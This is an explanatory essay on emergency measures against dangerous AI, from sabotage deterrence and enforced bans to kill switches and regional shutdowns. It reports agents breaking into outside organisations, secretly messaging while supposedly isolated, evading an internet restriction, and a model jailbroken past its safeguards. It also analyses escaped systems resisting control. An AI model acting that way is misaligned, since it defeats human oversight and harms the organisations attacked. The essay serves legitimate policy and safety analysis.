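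Officials also need to decide in advance what would make them stop. A fixed limit on side effects may be too simple, because the acceptable harm depends on the danger. In the calculation for 1976, the vaccine would have saved the life of about one person in 4,800 if a pandemic had occurred. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, vaccination would have been worth continuing unless it killed more than about one person in 240,000. If the chance had fallen to 0.1%, the limit would have been one in 4.8 million. The measured risk of 1 in 2 million falls between those limits, so it could have justified continuing in March and stopping in December.

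Monitoring has to cover both the danger and the measure, with a baseline for each. If officials had published the normal death rate among elderly people before October, they might have prevented much of the alarm over Pittsburgh. If a country used stratospheric particles, droughts would still occur for other reasons, and its neighbours would want to know which ones it had caused. Unless scientists had agreed beforehand how to identify those droughts, each drought could set off a dispute about whether to stop. Independent scientists should have access to the measurements, since the people running a programme have reasons to continue it.

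An expiry date ends a measure unless someone renews it, so officials who want to keep it must justify it again with current evidence, and critics don't have to prove that it has become unnecessary. If Ford's approval of vaccination had expired on 30 September, his advisers would have had to explain why they still wanted to vaccinate everyone after six months without another outbreak. The German law that closed schools for about ten weeks had an expiry date.

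But a measure shouldn't end automatically if ending it is dangerous. If particle injections stopped as soon as permission expired, they could cause a termination shock, so the expiry date should instead start a gradual reduction. Phasing out 1°C of cooling over 50 years would add 0.2°C of warming per decade to the warming that greenhouse gases were causing at the time. Ending a long shutdown of AI services would need similar care if hospitals had reorganised to work without them. In the opening example, power that came back automatically after an hour could allow an escaped AI system to spread again. Before cutting the power, officials need to decide whether it should stay off or come back on if the deadline passes without a decision.

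## Whether one actor may act alone

A country could send up aircraft to cool the planet with reflective particles without anyone's permission, and every other country would be affected. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that can each do this. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits exceed the harms and goes ahead.

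The unilateralist's curse is the problem that, when many actors can each take a step alone, the one who most overestimates its value tends to take it. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Principle of Conformity" presents a model in which this happens even though every actor wants only the common good and errors of judgement are as likely to favour caution as action.

### Why more actors make more mistakes

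Suppose an action has a true value of −1, so it does more harm than good. Each actor estimates that value with a random error, and the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Anyone whose estimate comes out above zero acts. An actor therefore goes wrong when its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. If N actors err independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is

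1 − 0.841<sup>N</sup>

If each actor independently has about a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does so is 50% for four actors, 82% for ten and 97% for twenty. Auctions have the same problem. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

A group can make fewer mistakes by changing its rule for who decides. The table applies four such rules to a group of ten actors, once for a harmful action worth −1 and once for a useful action worth +1.

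| Rule | Harmful action goes ahead | Useful action fails |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 82% | Almost never |
| One chosen actor decides | 16% | 16% |
| At least six of the ten must agree | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Anyone may veto | Almost never | 82% |

If any member of a group can veto an action, the group will block useful actions too often, just as it will take harmful ones too often if any member can act alone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can block a resolution. If the five judged independently and cared only about the common good, at least one would block a resolution worth +1 about 58% of the time. Actual vetoes often reflect national interests as well.

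All these figures assume independent errors. If ten governments rely on the same reading of a satellite photograph, they are right or wrong together, and every rule in the table fails about 16% of the time.

### Remedies for the curse

Actors can start by sharing their evidence, but that takes time, and people may still disagree once they all know the same facts.

An actor can also lower its own estimate of an action's value. Its decision to act makes a difference only if everyone else holds back, and their restraint is evidence that it has overrated the action. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when actions are as likely to be good as bad, each of two actors should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. With the threshold at 1, four actors take an action worth −1 about 9% of the time, instead of 50% without the adjustment, and still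 take one worth +1 about 94% of the time. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* therefore treats it as a mistake to think that actors are inherently subject to the curse. But the right adjustment depends on how many others could act and how correlated their errors are, which officials in an emergency seldom know.

The remaining remedy is to defer to a law, a vote or, if nobody can organise one, a guess at how a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975. It is less clear who should vote. A vote among those able to act leaves out the people the action would affect and anyone who never acquired the means to act because they thought the action wrong.

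Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support deference. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. Many of the celebrated cases also involved publishing something that others could then examine and dispute, whereas an air strike kills people before anyone can check the reasons for it.

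### When a state may strike first

International law limits when a state may attack on its own judgement that it is in danger. In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been supplying rebels in Canada. At least one man died. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote in 1841 that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Britain accepted this test and claimed to have met it.

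The United Nations Charter of 1945 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers conclude that a state must wait for the attack to begin. Others think the Charter left intact an older right to strike when an attack is imminent. Few accept a right to strike at a danger that is merely feared. In 1981 the Security Council condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor that Israel said would have produced material for weapons.

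The United States argued in 2002 that the concept of an imminent threat should expand to cover terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. A United Nations panel rejected this in 2004. It held that a state with good evidence of a more distant threat should take it to the Security Council, because if one state may act alone on such evidence, all may. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), writes that a preemptive war, meant to strike just before the enemy does, may be legal, but a preventive one usually isn't.

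Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a more flexible test in 2012. He would also consider how likely the attack is, how large it would be, and whether the state will have another chance to stop it. This test would help a government that believes a rival's AI project will soon be impossible to stop. But the government that wants to strike would itself estimate when its last chance will pass.

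A harder problem for such a government is that building an AI system isn't an armed attack. If the government fears that the system will escape its makers' control, the makers may have no hostile intention. A state can sometimes excuse breaking international law by pleading necessity, but that plea doesn't cover aggression. Covert sabotage that destroys nothing may not count as force, so the law of self-defence matters most for attacks with bombs and missiles.

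### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal for using force against AI projects. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could dominate every other state.
2. If that state lost control of the system, it would endanger everyone.
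3. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project in either case.
4. They are able to stop it, because large data centres are hard to bury or defend.
5. A state that expects sabotage won't make the attempt.

The three authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They describe a series of escalating measures, starting with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. Open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems come next, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. They think missile strikes are probably unnecessary.

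They admit that a state could misread a limited cyberattack and retaliate too strongly, that strikes could endanger nearby cities, and that saboteurs could disable data centres that only run everyday services. They recommend agreeing on the ladder in advance, building data centres in remote places and allowing inspections.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says a state can expect sabotage if any rival thinks its project poses an unacceptable risk. This rule is the most exposed to the unilateralist's curse. If five rivals watch a harmless project, and each independently has a 5% chance per year of mistaking it for a dangerous one, the chance of unjustified sabotage is about 23% per year. But the curse also affects the decision to build superintelligence, because the developer who most underrates the danger will tend to build it first. Sabotage might therefore prevent a developer's unilateral mistake,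 or it might itself be a mistake.

#### Misread signals

Critics doubt that governments could tell when to attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan's proponents acknowledge. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that no obvious threshold separates tolerable progress from the kind that would justify a war.

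Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that there is a usable threshold, the point at which AI systems design their successors without human involvement, which they call an intelligence recursion. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs exact thresholds. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks might bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the country's power grid.

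The comparison is only partly convincing. Everyone would notice if the American grid failed, so only the response would be uncertain. With AI, rivals may not know whether the triggering event has happened.

#### Escalation

The leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Mazarr argues that neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using its nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues at RAND warned earlier that MAIM could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) prefers deterrence to a race, but warns that the situation would be dangerous if AI projects became so resistant to hacking and other sabotage that only the threat of missiles remained.

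Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their plan. A frightened government might attack even if no one had written a doctrine. But they also expect governments to become more willing to accept such attacks as the dangers of superintelligence become clearer. If that happens, mistaken attacks could become more common along with justified ones.

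Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and few governments would fight a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. The risk would rise if a rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Rendall and colleagues compare this situation to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war.

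#### Racing

A threat of sabotage could make a state hurry. Mazarr argues that whoever reached superintelligence first could prevent the attack, so the threat might fail when it mattered most. He also observed in an earlier RAND commentary that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on defence, which would slow it down. Rivals could also reserve their threats for the riskiest methods and so push it towards safer ones. This might work on a government that can get most of what it wants from safer AI, but it is less likely to work on one that thinks coming second means subjugation.

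#### Error about the danger

The case for sabotage also depends on how much power superintelligence would bring. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that superintelligence wouldn't let a state safely disarm a nuclear rival, because the rival could use decoys, isolated computer networks and other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, fear of domination is a poor reason to attack a nuclear power's project, although the danger of losing control of the AI remains. Mueller's chapter explains that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whatever it can actually do, so a mistaken fear of domination could still be deadly.

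In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether any state could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

Other strategists would protect AI projects instead of leaving them vulnerable to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States disperse and defend its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly favours resilience over winning the race or restricting progress. Hendrycks and Khoja regard some kinds of hardening against attack as provocative, because rivals could no longer stop a dangerous project.

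The choice depends partly on which danger is greater. Well-protected data centres give nervous rivals less reason to strike first, because a strike would achieve less. But if a project's own managers are failing to control it, protection makes it harder for anyone else to halt it.

### A ban that states enforce with air strikes

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Time* for an international ban on training the most powerful AI systems. Under his proposal, governments would shut down large computing clusters, track the sale of advanced chips and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, with no exceptions for militaries. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, members should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike.

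His reason was that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would most likely kill everyone. He accepted that enforcement could lead to war, and wrote that nuclear-armed members should run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. He meant force by states, announced beforehand and avoidable by anyone who obeyed the ban, and he later stressed that he wasn't proposing a nuclear first strike or violence by individuals.

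Whether one actor may act alone depends largely on whether he is right about the danger. Suppose a strike halves a cluster's chance of killing 8 billion people but might start a nuclear war that kills 1 billion. The figures are invented and leave out people killed by the strike itself.

| Chance that the cluster causes extinction | Expected deaths prevented | Highest acceptable chance of nuclear war |
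|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 billion | Even certain war would pass |
| 1% | 40 million | 4% |
| 0.1% | 4 million | 0.4% |

The strike is easy to justify for someone who agrees with Yudkowsky, but someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should reject it unless escalation is very unlikely. The strike may also achieve less than assumed in the table. If the country rebuilds the cluster underground a year later, the attack will mostly have delayed the danger.

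Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeated the case for a treaty in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They put warnings and diplomacy before any attack. Supporters can answer the charge of recklessness by arguing that an unenforced ban protects nobody. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that states would break a treaty if nobody threatened force, but they think a voluntary moratorium is unrealistic, partly because militaries want the abilities it would prohibit.

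A ban of this kind has an advantage over MAIM because inspectors can count chips and measure a cluster's power supply more easily than they can judge whether AI systems inside it have taken over the research. The advantage may shrink as better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. For this reason, Yudkowsky wanted to lower the cap over time, which would bring more ordinary computing under the ban.

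### Pivotal acts by a single developer

Yudkowsky has also written about a more extreme form of acting alone, the pivotal act. The developer of the first powerful AI system that reliably follows instructions would use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. The argument is that less careful developers would catch up within months or a few years and any one of them could make a fatal mistake, so the leading developer must act before then.

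Eliezer Yudkowsky's usual example of a drastic emergency measure is an AI system that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he said he wasn't recommending this, only showing roughly how powerful such an act would have to be. He admitted that it was politically unacceptable and that using tiny machines to find and destroy processors everywhere would be needlessly hard to do safely. Hospitals and scientists use the same chips, so the attack would also harm people who aren't involved in AI development.

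The AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised such plans in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He argued that a laboratory that intends to shut down its competitors by force gives them reason to distrust it, which makes cooperation harder and a race more likely. He argued that the intention also harms the laboratory, because its staff have to work with people who are planning to override everyone else. He also rejected the inference that because someone must stop dangerous AI projects, one developer must do it alone. A developer with a safe and powerful system could demonstrate it to governments and help them regulate other developers.

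Defenders of pivotal acts doubt that governments would respond in time. Soares pointed out in 2022 that even the COVID-19 pandemic hadn't led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. This is a fair reason not to rely on governments suddenly changing their minds, but it doesn't make one company's secret plan safer.

Rivals would also have reason to intervene before the act. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if the American government started a project to win a monopoly on superintelligence, China would not wait to see whether the project succeeded or lost control of its system. A private laboratory with the same aim would be easier to attack.

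The developer also has to be right that its own system is safe. If several developers have powerful systems and each would act once it felt confident that its system was safe, the developer that most overrates its system's safety is the most likely to act. Its pivotal act could then cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

### Force that others have authorised

The use of force can rest on three kinds of authority. The target state may have consented in advance, for example by signing a treaty that lets inspectors disable a forbidden cluster. The Security Council may have authorised force, which it can do in response to any threat to peace, even if no attack is imminent. Or a state or group of states may have decided to use force on its own authority.

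The air strikes Yudkowsky proposed would often hit countries that had not joined the treaty, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. Even if a hundred members agreed to bomb a computing cluster in such a country, they would still need a valid claim of self-defence or the UN Security Council's approval. Their agreement would reduce the risk that one government's mistake started a war, but it wouldn't make the strike legal.

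The Council's approval would be hardest to get in the cases where it mattered most, because the United States and China are permanent members and each could veto force against its own AI projects. In practice, the Council could authorise strikes only against weaker countries that no permanent member protects.

States have sometimes bypassed the veto. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop attacks on civilians in Kosovo. It acted without the Council's authorisation, which Russia and China would have blocked. The bombing killed about 500 civilians. An independent commission later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". NATO acts by consensus, so any of its 19 members could have stopped the operation, which gave some protection against a single government's error. But the allies shared intelligence and interests, so their judgements were far from independent.

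Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which several states would control together. If five states held such a switch and judged as independently as the actors in the earlier model, they could set different thresholds for different measures. A temporary pause might need only two votes, because people can quickly undo it. The states would then order about 18% of harmful pauses but fail to order only 0.3% of useful ones. Destroying the hardware might need four votes, which would swap the two error rates. If the host country disconnected the switch, the other states would again have to choose between using force without its consent and letting the project continue.

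## What it would cost to shut down or restrict AI systems

Whether one company or five states control an off-switch for AI, they have to decide how much to switch off, from one customer's access to a whole region's power. Broader measures are more likely to reach the dangerous system, but they also harm more people, since a regional blackout stops hospitals, payments and deliveries.

### From one user to a regional power grid

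Feldgoise and colleagues, most of whom work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, group kill switches by the level of the technology they act on, from chips and buildings to networks and software. Measures at each level can be narrow or broad. An operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and a network company can block one internet address or cut the links between many. Officials can therefore judge a measure's side effects better from its breadth than from its level.

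Gruetzemacher sorts measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 measures affect at most a single facility. Class 1 measures restrict critical infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions or disrupting networks. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure, such as electricity, over a wide area. The table applies his classes to six measures. He doesn't classify user blocks, capability limits or model suspensions individually, but a developer can impose all of them without disrupting infrastructure, so they fit Class 0.

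| Measure | What it could stop | Who else it would hurt | How far people can undo it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Block a user** | Misuse by one customer | Colleagues who share the account, or the wrong person | Fully, within minutes | 0 |
| **Limit a capability** | One kind of misuse, such as help with break-ins | Security staff who need the same help for defence | Within hours, though attackers may have exploited the gap | 0 |
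| **Suspend a model** | All use of it through its developer | Every customer who relies on it | Within days, though lost business may not return | 0 |
| **Close a data centre** | Systems that run only there | Anyone whose records or services share the building | Within hours, or weeks if equipment or data are damaged | 0 for one, 1 for several |
| **Cut networks** | Spread and coordination between sites | Almost everyone in the area | Within hours or days, but failed emergency calls may have cost lives | 1 |
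| **Cut power across a region** | Systems there that have no supply of their own | Everyone, and patients most of all | Within hours or days, but deaths are permanent | 2 |

Blocking users, limiting capabilities and suspending a model work only while the developer controls every copy, so they can't stop a stolen copy or a system that has spread to other machines. Feldgoise and colleagues think that narrow measures could stop a criminal who uses a commercial model, but that stopping an agent that escapes without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once.

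*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates controls inside data centres as technically ready to use. It gives controls on personal computers its lowest rating, meaning they lack even working prototypes. If an escaped system has spread to personal computers, finding every copy may be impossible. The paper also suggests making it harder for such a system to gain resources, for example with stricter identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms. These checks would burden honest customers but harm far fewer people than a blackout.

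There may be few options between closing one data centre and cutting a network. Gruetzemacher thinks that an incident involving more than one data centre is unlikely to involve only two or three, so the next available response would be much more disruptive. This can be a reason to act early. Suppose officials can close one building now, which kills five people, or wait an hour for a conclusive test. If they wait and the danger proves real, they will have to cut the network across a region, which kills 100. Even without counting any harm the AI system does during that hour, closing the building now kills fewer people in expectation if the danger is more than 5% likely to be real.

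Officials also need to know who can carry out the order. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that the organisation with technical control of a switch may not be the developer of the AI system. Before giving an order, officials would have to identify the source of the incident and the least disruptive measure that would halt it, and find out whom to contact and how to verify that the measure worked.

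Some measures could start automatically. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, such as when many AI systems interact too fast for people to supervise. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too quickly. If an AI system is actively resisting control, he instead recommends deliberate, step-by-step escalation. He reserves Class 2 for an imminent loss of human power. He thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for this class because a false alarm would do so much harm. He wants high-confidence verification first, though he admits it may not be available in time.

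He also proposes that officials use a class of measure once the incident's damage roughly equals the damage the measure would do. This rules out causing a blackout to stop a nuisance, but it is too lenient when the danger or the remedy is uncertain. Suppose a shutdown would kill 1,000 people and an escaped system would kill 1,500. If there is a 50% chance that the alert is real and a 50% chance that the shutdown would work, the shutdown prevents only 375 expected deaths. The rule should also count only damage that officials can still prevent, because a shutdown can't help after an incident has killed 10,000 people and ended.

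### OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably been responsible. Its staff have 30 minutes to check an alert, but that time starts only when somebody receives the alert.

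OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. In this type of training, developers reward a model for successful behaviour. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said it had also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

On 20 September an agent in another training run got around a restriction on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced that it was pausing all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident of additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked this wider pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1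 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

Anthropic, another AI company, disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning work for several weeks.

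These pauses mostly delayed the companies' own work. While OpenAI held back training in August, customers could keep using models that were already on sale, and the company could restart a run whenever it chose. Because the pauses did so little harm to bystanders, even a fairly small chance of preventing another break-in could justify one. But a company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors, and if it expects that, it may resume too soon.

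Halting evaluations also has a side effect, because some dangers come to light only in tests. If a company stops testing a model but keeps selling it, customers may discover those dangers instead.

The 20 September incident came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. That doesn't prove the August pause was useless, since nobody knows what would have happened without it. A pause gives engineers time to fix problems, but if they miss one, the danger returns when training resumes.

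### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 was a forced restriction, a limit that an AI system's operator is ordered to impose on it. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only days earlier as a version of Mythos 5, its most advanced model, with extra safeguards for public use.

The US Commerce Department ordered the suspension on 12 June 2026. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an order requiring an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees and that the company disabled customer access to both models. An online service can't easily check the nationality of every user, which may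 explain why Anthropic did not cut off foreigners alone.

The government acted because a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had reported a jailbreak, a way to make a model ignore its safeguards. The government feared that the jailbreak gave Fable users the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

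The department let selected organisations use Mythos again in late June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that this followed a review of national security concerns. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, to the public for Fable but only to vetted American organisations for Mythos.

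NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) describes the shutdown as commercially costly but gives no figure. It also reports that critics complained the suspension gave Chinese developers time to catch up. Neither Anthropic nor the government explained what technical changes had made the models safe enough to restore, so outsiders can't tell whether the 18-day suspension was too long or too short.

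The case for the suspension depends largely on what attackers could have used instead. If, for illustration, 80% of them could have done the same harm with another model, suspending Fable would have removed at most 20% of the danger. Anthropic's reply is therefore relevant, but similar weaknesses in other models matter less if those models are less capable. Of two equally simple jailbreaks, the worse is the one that unlocks a greater ability to find security flaws.

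The measure may also have been unnecessary, because the department could have given Anthropic a few days to fix the safeguards or restricted only requests that involved hacking. Officials could answer that a fix might have failed and that attackers might have acted within those days. Outsiders can't judge whether the measure was necessary without the details of the jailbreak.

Suspending Fable probably harmed customers less than suspending an established model would, because they had had only a few days to build their work around Fable. Restricting a model before release does even less harm, because customers can't yet depend on it. The White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI complied but objected to making such requests normal practice. Other customers lost the models' benefits for a time.

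ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes security executives who expect more disruption at companies that have built their work around one model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that such work could stop overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks small companies are more exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few advanced models and can't afford a wide range of alternatives.

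### Evidence from outages and internet shutdowns

No government has yet shut down AI services across an economy, so estimates rely on other kinds of disruption. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff spent days repairing many machines by hand. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Tully and colleagues (2025) detected disruptions to computer services at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they studied, but they didn't measure how many people the outage harmed.

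Closing a data centre can interrupt many services at once. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took 647 online systems out of service. The fire directly damaged 96 of them, and officials switched off the rest to protect them. About two weeks later, roughly 30% of the systems were working again. The fire also destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no outside backup. An orderly shutdown wouldn't burn the equipment, but it would reveal the same lack of backups.

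Network failures can also hamper the people who have to repair them. In July 2022 more than 12 million customers of the Canadian company Rogers lost service, some for over a day. Debit card payments failed across the country, and some people couldn't reach emergency services. Rogers engineers struggled to coordinate the repair because many relied on the company's own network. Officials who order a network cut would need a way to tell operators when to end it that doesn't depend on that network.

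Some governments have cut off their whole country's internet. Egypt did so for five days during the protests of January and February 2011, and the OECD estimated the direct cost at $90 million, or $18 million a day. In 2016 the consultancy Deloitte estimated that a shutdown would cost a highly connected country about $23.6 million a day for every 10 million inhabitants. For the United States, with about 340 million people, that would be roughly $800 million a day.

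The Egyptian shutdown may also have failed to curb the protests. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that it helped spread them, because people who could no longer follow events from home went out to see for themselves. The case suggests that a shutdown can strengthen what it is meant to stop, though protesters aren't a good model of an escaped AI system.

Power cuts provide the best evidence on how many deaths a shutdown could cause. The blackout of August 2003 affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that New York City, with about 8 million people, had about 90 more deaths than normally expected during the blackout. At that rate, a similar blackout in a region of 10 million would kill about 110 people. In the opening example, a power cut had a 20% chance of stopping an escaped system. If it blacked out a region that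 size, the cut would save more people than it killed, on average, only if the system would otherwise kill more than 550.

The harm from shutting down AI systems could be smaller or larger than these comparisons suggest. Officials could warn hospitals before a planned cut, which nobody could do in 2003, and that blackout happened in hot weather. The cost of Egypt's shutdown is hard to separate from the cost of the unrest. But people now depend on computer networks far more than they did in 2003 or 2011, and most of these disruptions were short and left other regions able to help. An AI system resisting control might also interfere with efforts to restore services.

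A shutdown may also do much more harm per day the longer it lasts. If a hospital has generator fuel for three days, the first day of a blackout may harm few of its patients and the fourth may kill many. Gruetzemacher warns that even a few days without digital infrastructure could cause severe shortages, because supply chains now rely on it. Multiplying the harm from the first day by 30 could therefore greatly underestimate the harm from a month-long shutdown.

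### RAND's study of last-resort options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three measures for the most extreme case. Vermeer assumes that an AI system has spread around the world, or probably will, and that officials have judged it a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and to the continuity of the US government. He chose measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might be able to carry out quickly on its own.

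| Measure | What would have to be true | Expected harm | Vermeer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space** | It disables enough of the AI's hardware, enough weapons are available, it weakens the AI more than it weakens people, and nuclear powers don't retaliate | Massive damage to electricity and communications, and possibly nuclear war | Probably not viable |
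| **Global internet shutdown** | The United States can control operators in many countries at once, and the AI can't communicate by other routes | Massive economic harm and serious harm to essential services | Very difficult, and unlikely to be fully effective |
| **AI sent against AI** | The tools can spread, compete with the rogue system and, in one version, stay under human control | Less damage to infrastructure, but the tools might themselves escape control | More promising, but highly speculative |

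#### Electromagnetic pulse

The pulse from Starfish Prime put out streetlights in Hawaii, but nobody knows how well a pulse would disable modern data centres. Vermeer notes that buildings weaken the pulse and that many devices have some protection against electrical surges. Carrying out an attack might be the only way to find out what it would do in real conditions. It might damage the electricity grid more than the computers it was meant to disable.

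A worldwide attack would probably need hundreds of nuclear explosions. Other governments couldn't easily distinguish it from the start of a nuclear war, and the explosions would cripple their infrastructure as well. If officials knew where the AI was running, Vermeer thinks cutting the power to that cluster of data centres or that region would probably be better.

#### Global internet shutdown

The internet has few central points of failure and many alternative routes, and much of it lies outside the United States. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect the whole internet fast enough to counter a rogue AI. A partial shutdown could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. Some shutdown methods would be easier for the United States to organise, but they would disable services designed for human convenience, which a capable AI might not need.

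Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and coordinate that work without the internet.

#### AI sent against AI

Vermeer considers two speculative kinds of tool. One would copy itself widely and use up the computing power the rogue system needs. The other would find the system and delete it. Both would need to spread into other people's computers, so a mistake in their design could create a second emergency.

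If developers restrict the hunting tool enough to keep it under control, it may lose to an unrestricted opponent. Giving it more independence may make it more effective but also more dangerous. It could have more computing power than the rogue system, though, because its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to take computing power wherever it could find it.

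Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, argues that these tools can't immediately cut off the power, networks and computers a system depends on. He would use them later, to remove a system that other measures had already contained.

Vermeer suggests combining the three measures, with an electromagnetic pulse as the last resort, but warns that even the combination might fail. He concludes that governments should prepare coordinated local and national responses and put more effort into preventing such a crisis. His study is preliminary and leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, so it doesn't show that every shutdown would fail.

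### When an extreme threat still doesn't justify the measure

The inequality p·e·L > C + q·M shows why these verdicts can be right even if the threat is extinction. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and a worldwide pulse would cut that chance by a fifth. The pulse would prevent 160 million expected deaths (p·e·L = 10% × 20% × 8 billion).

Suppose also that losing electricity would kill 10 million people, and that there is a 20% chance of a nuclear war that kills 2 billion. The expected number of deaths is 410 million, far more than the pulse prevents. To be worth using, the pulse would have to remove more than half of the danger. These figures are invented, but the example shows that officials can't justify the pulse just by pointing out that the AI might kill everyone.

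The result is sensitive to the risk of war. With the other figures unchanged, the pulse passes if that risk is below 7.5%. Officials would have little basis for judging whether it is, since no government has ever explained to nuclear-armed rivals that hundreds of explosions overhead weren't an attack.

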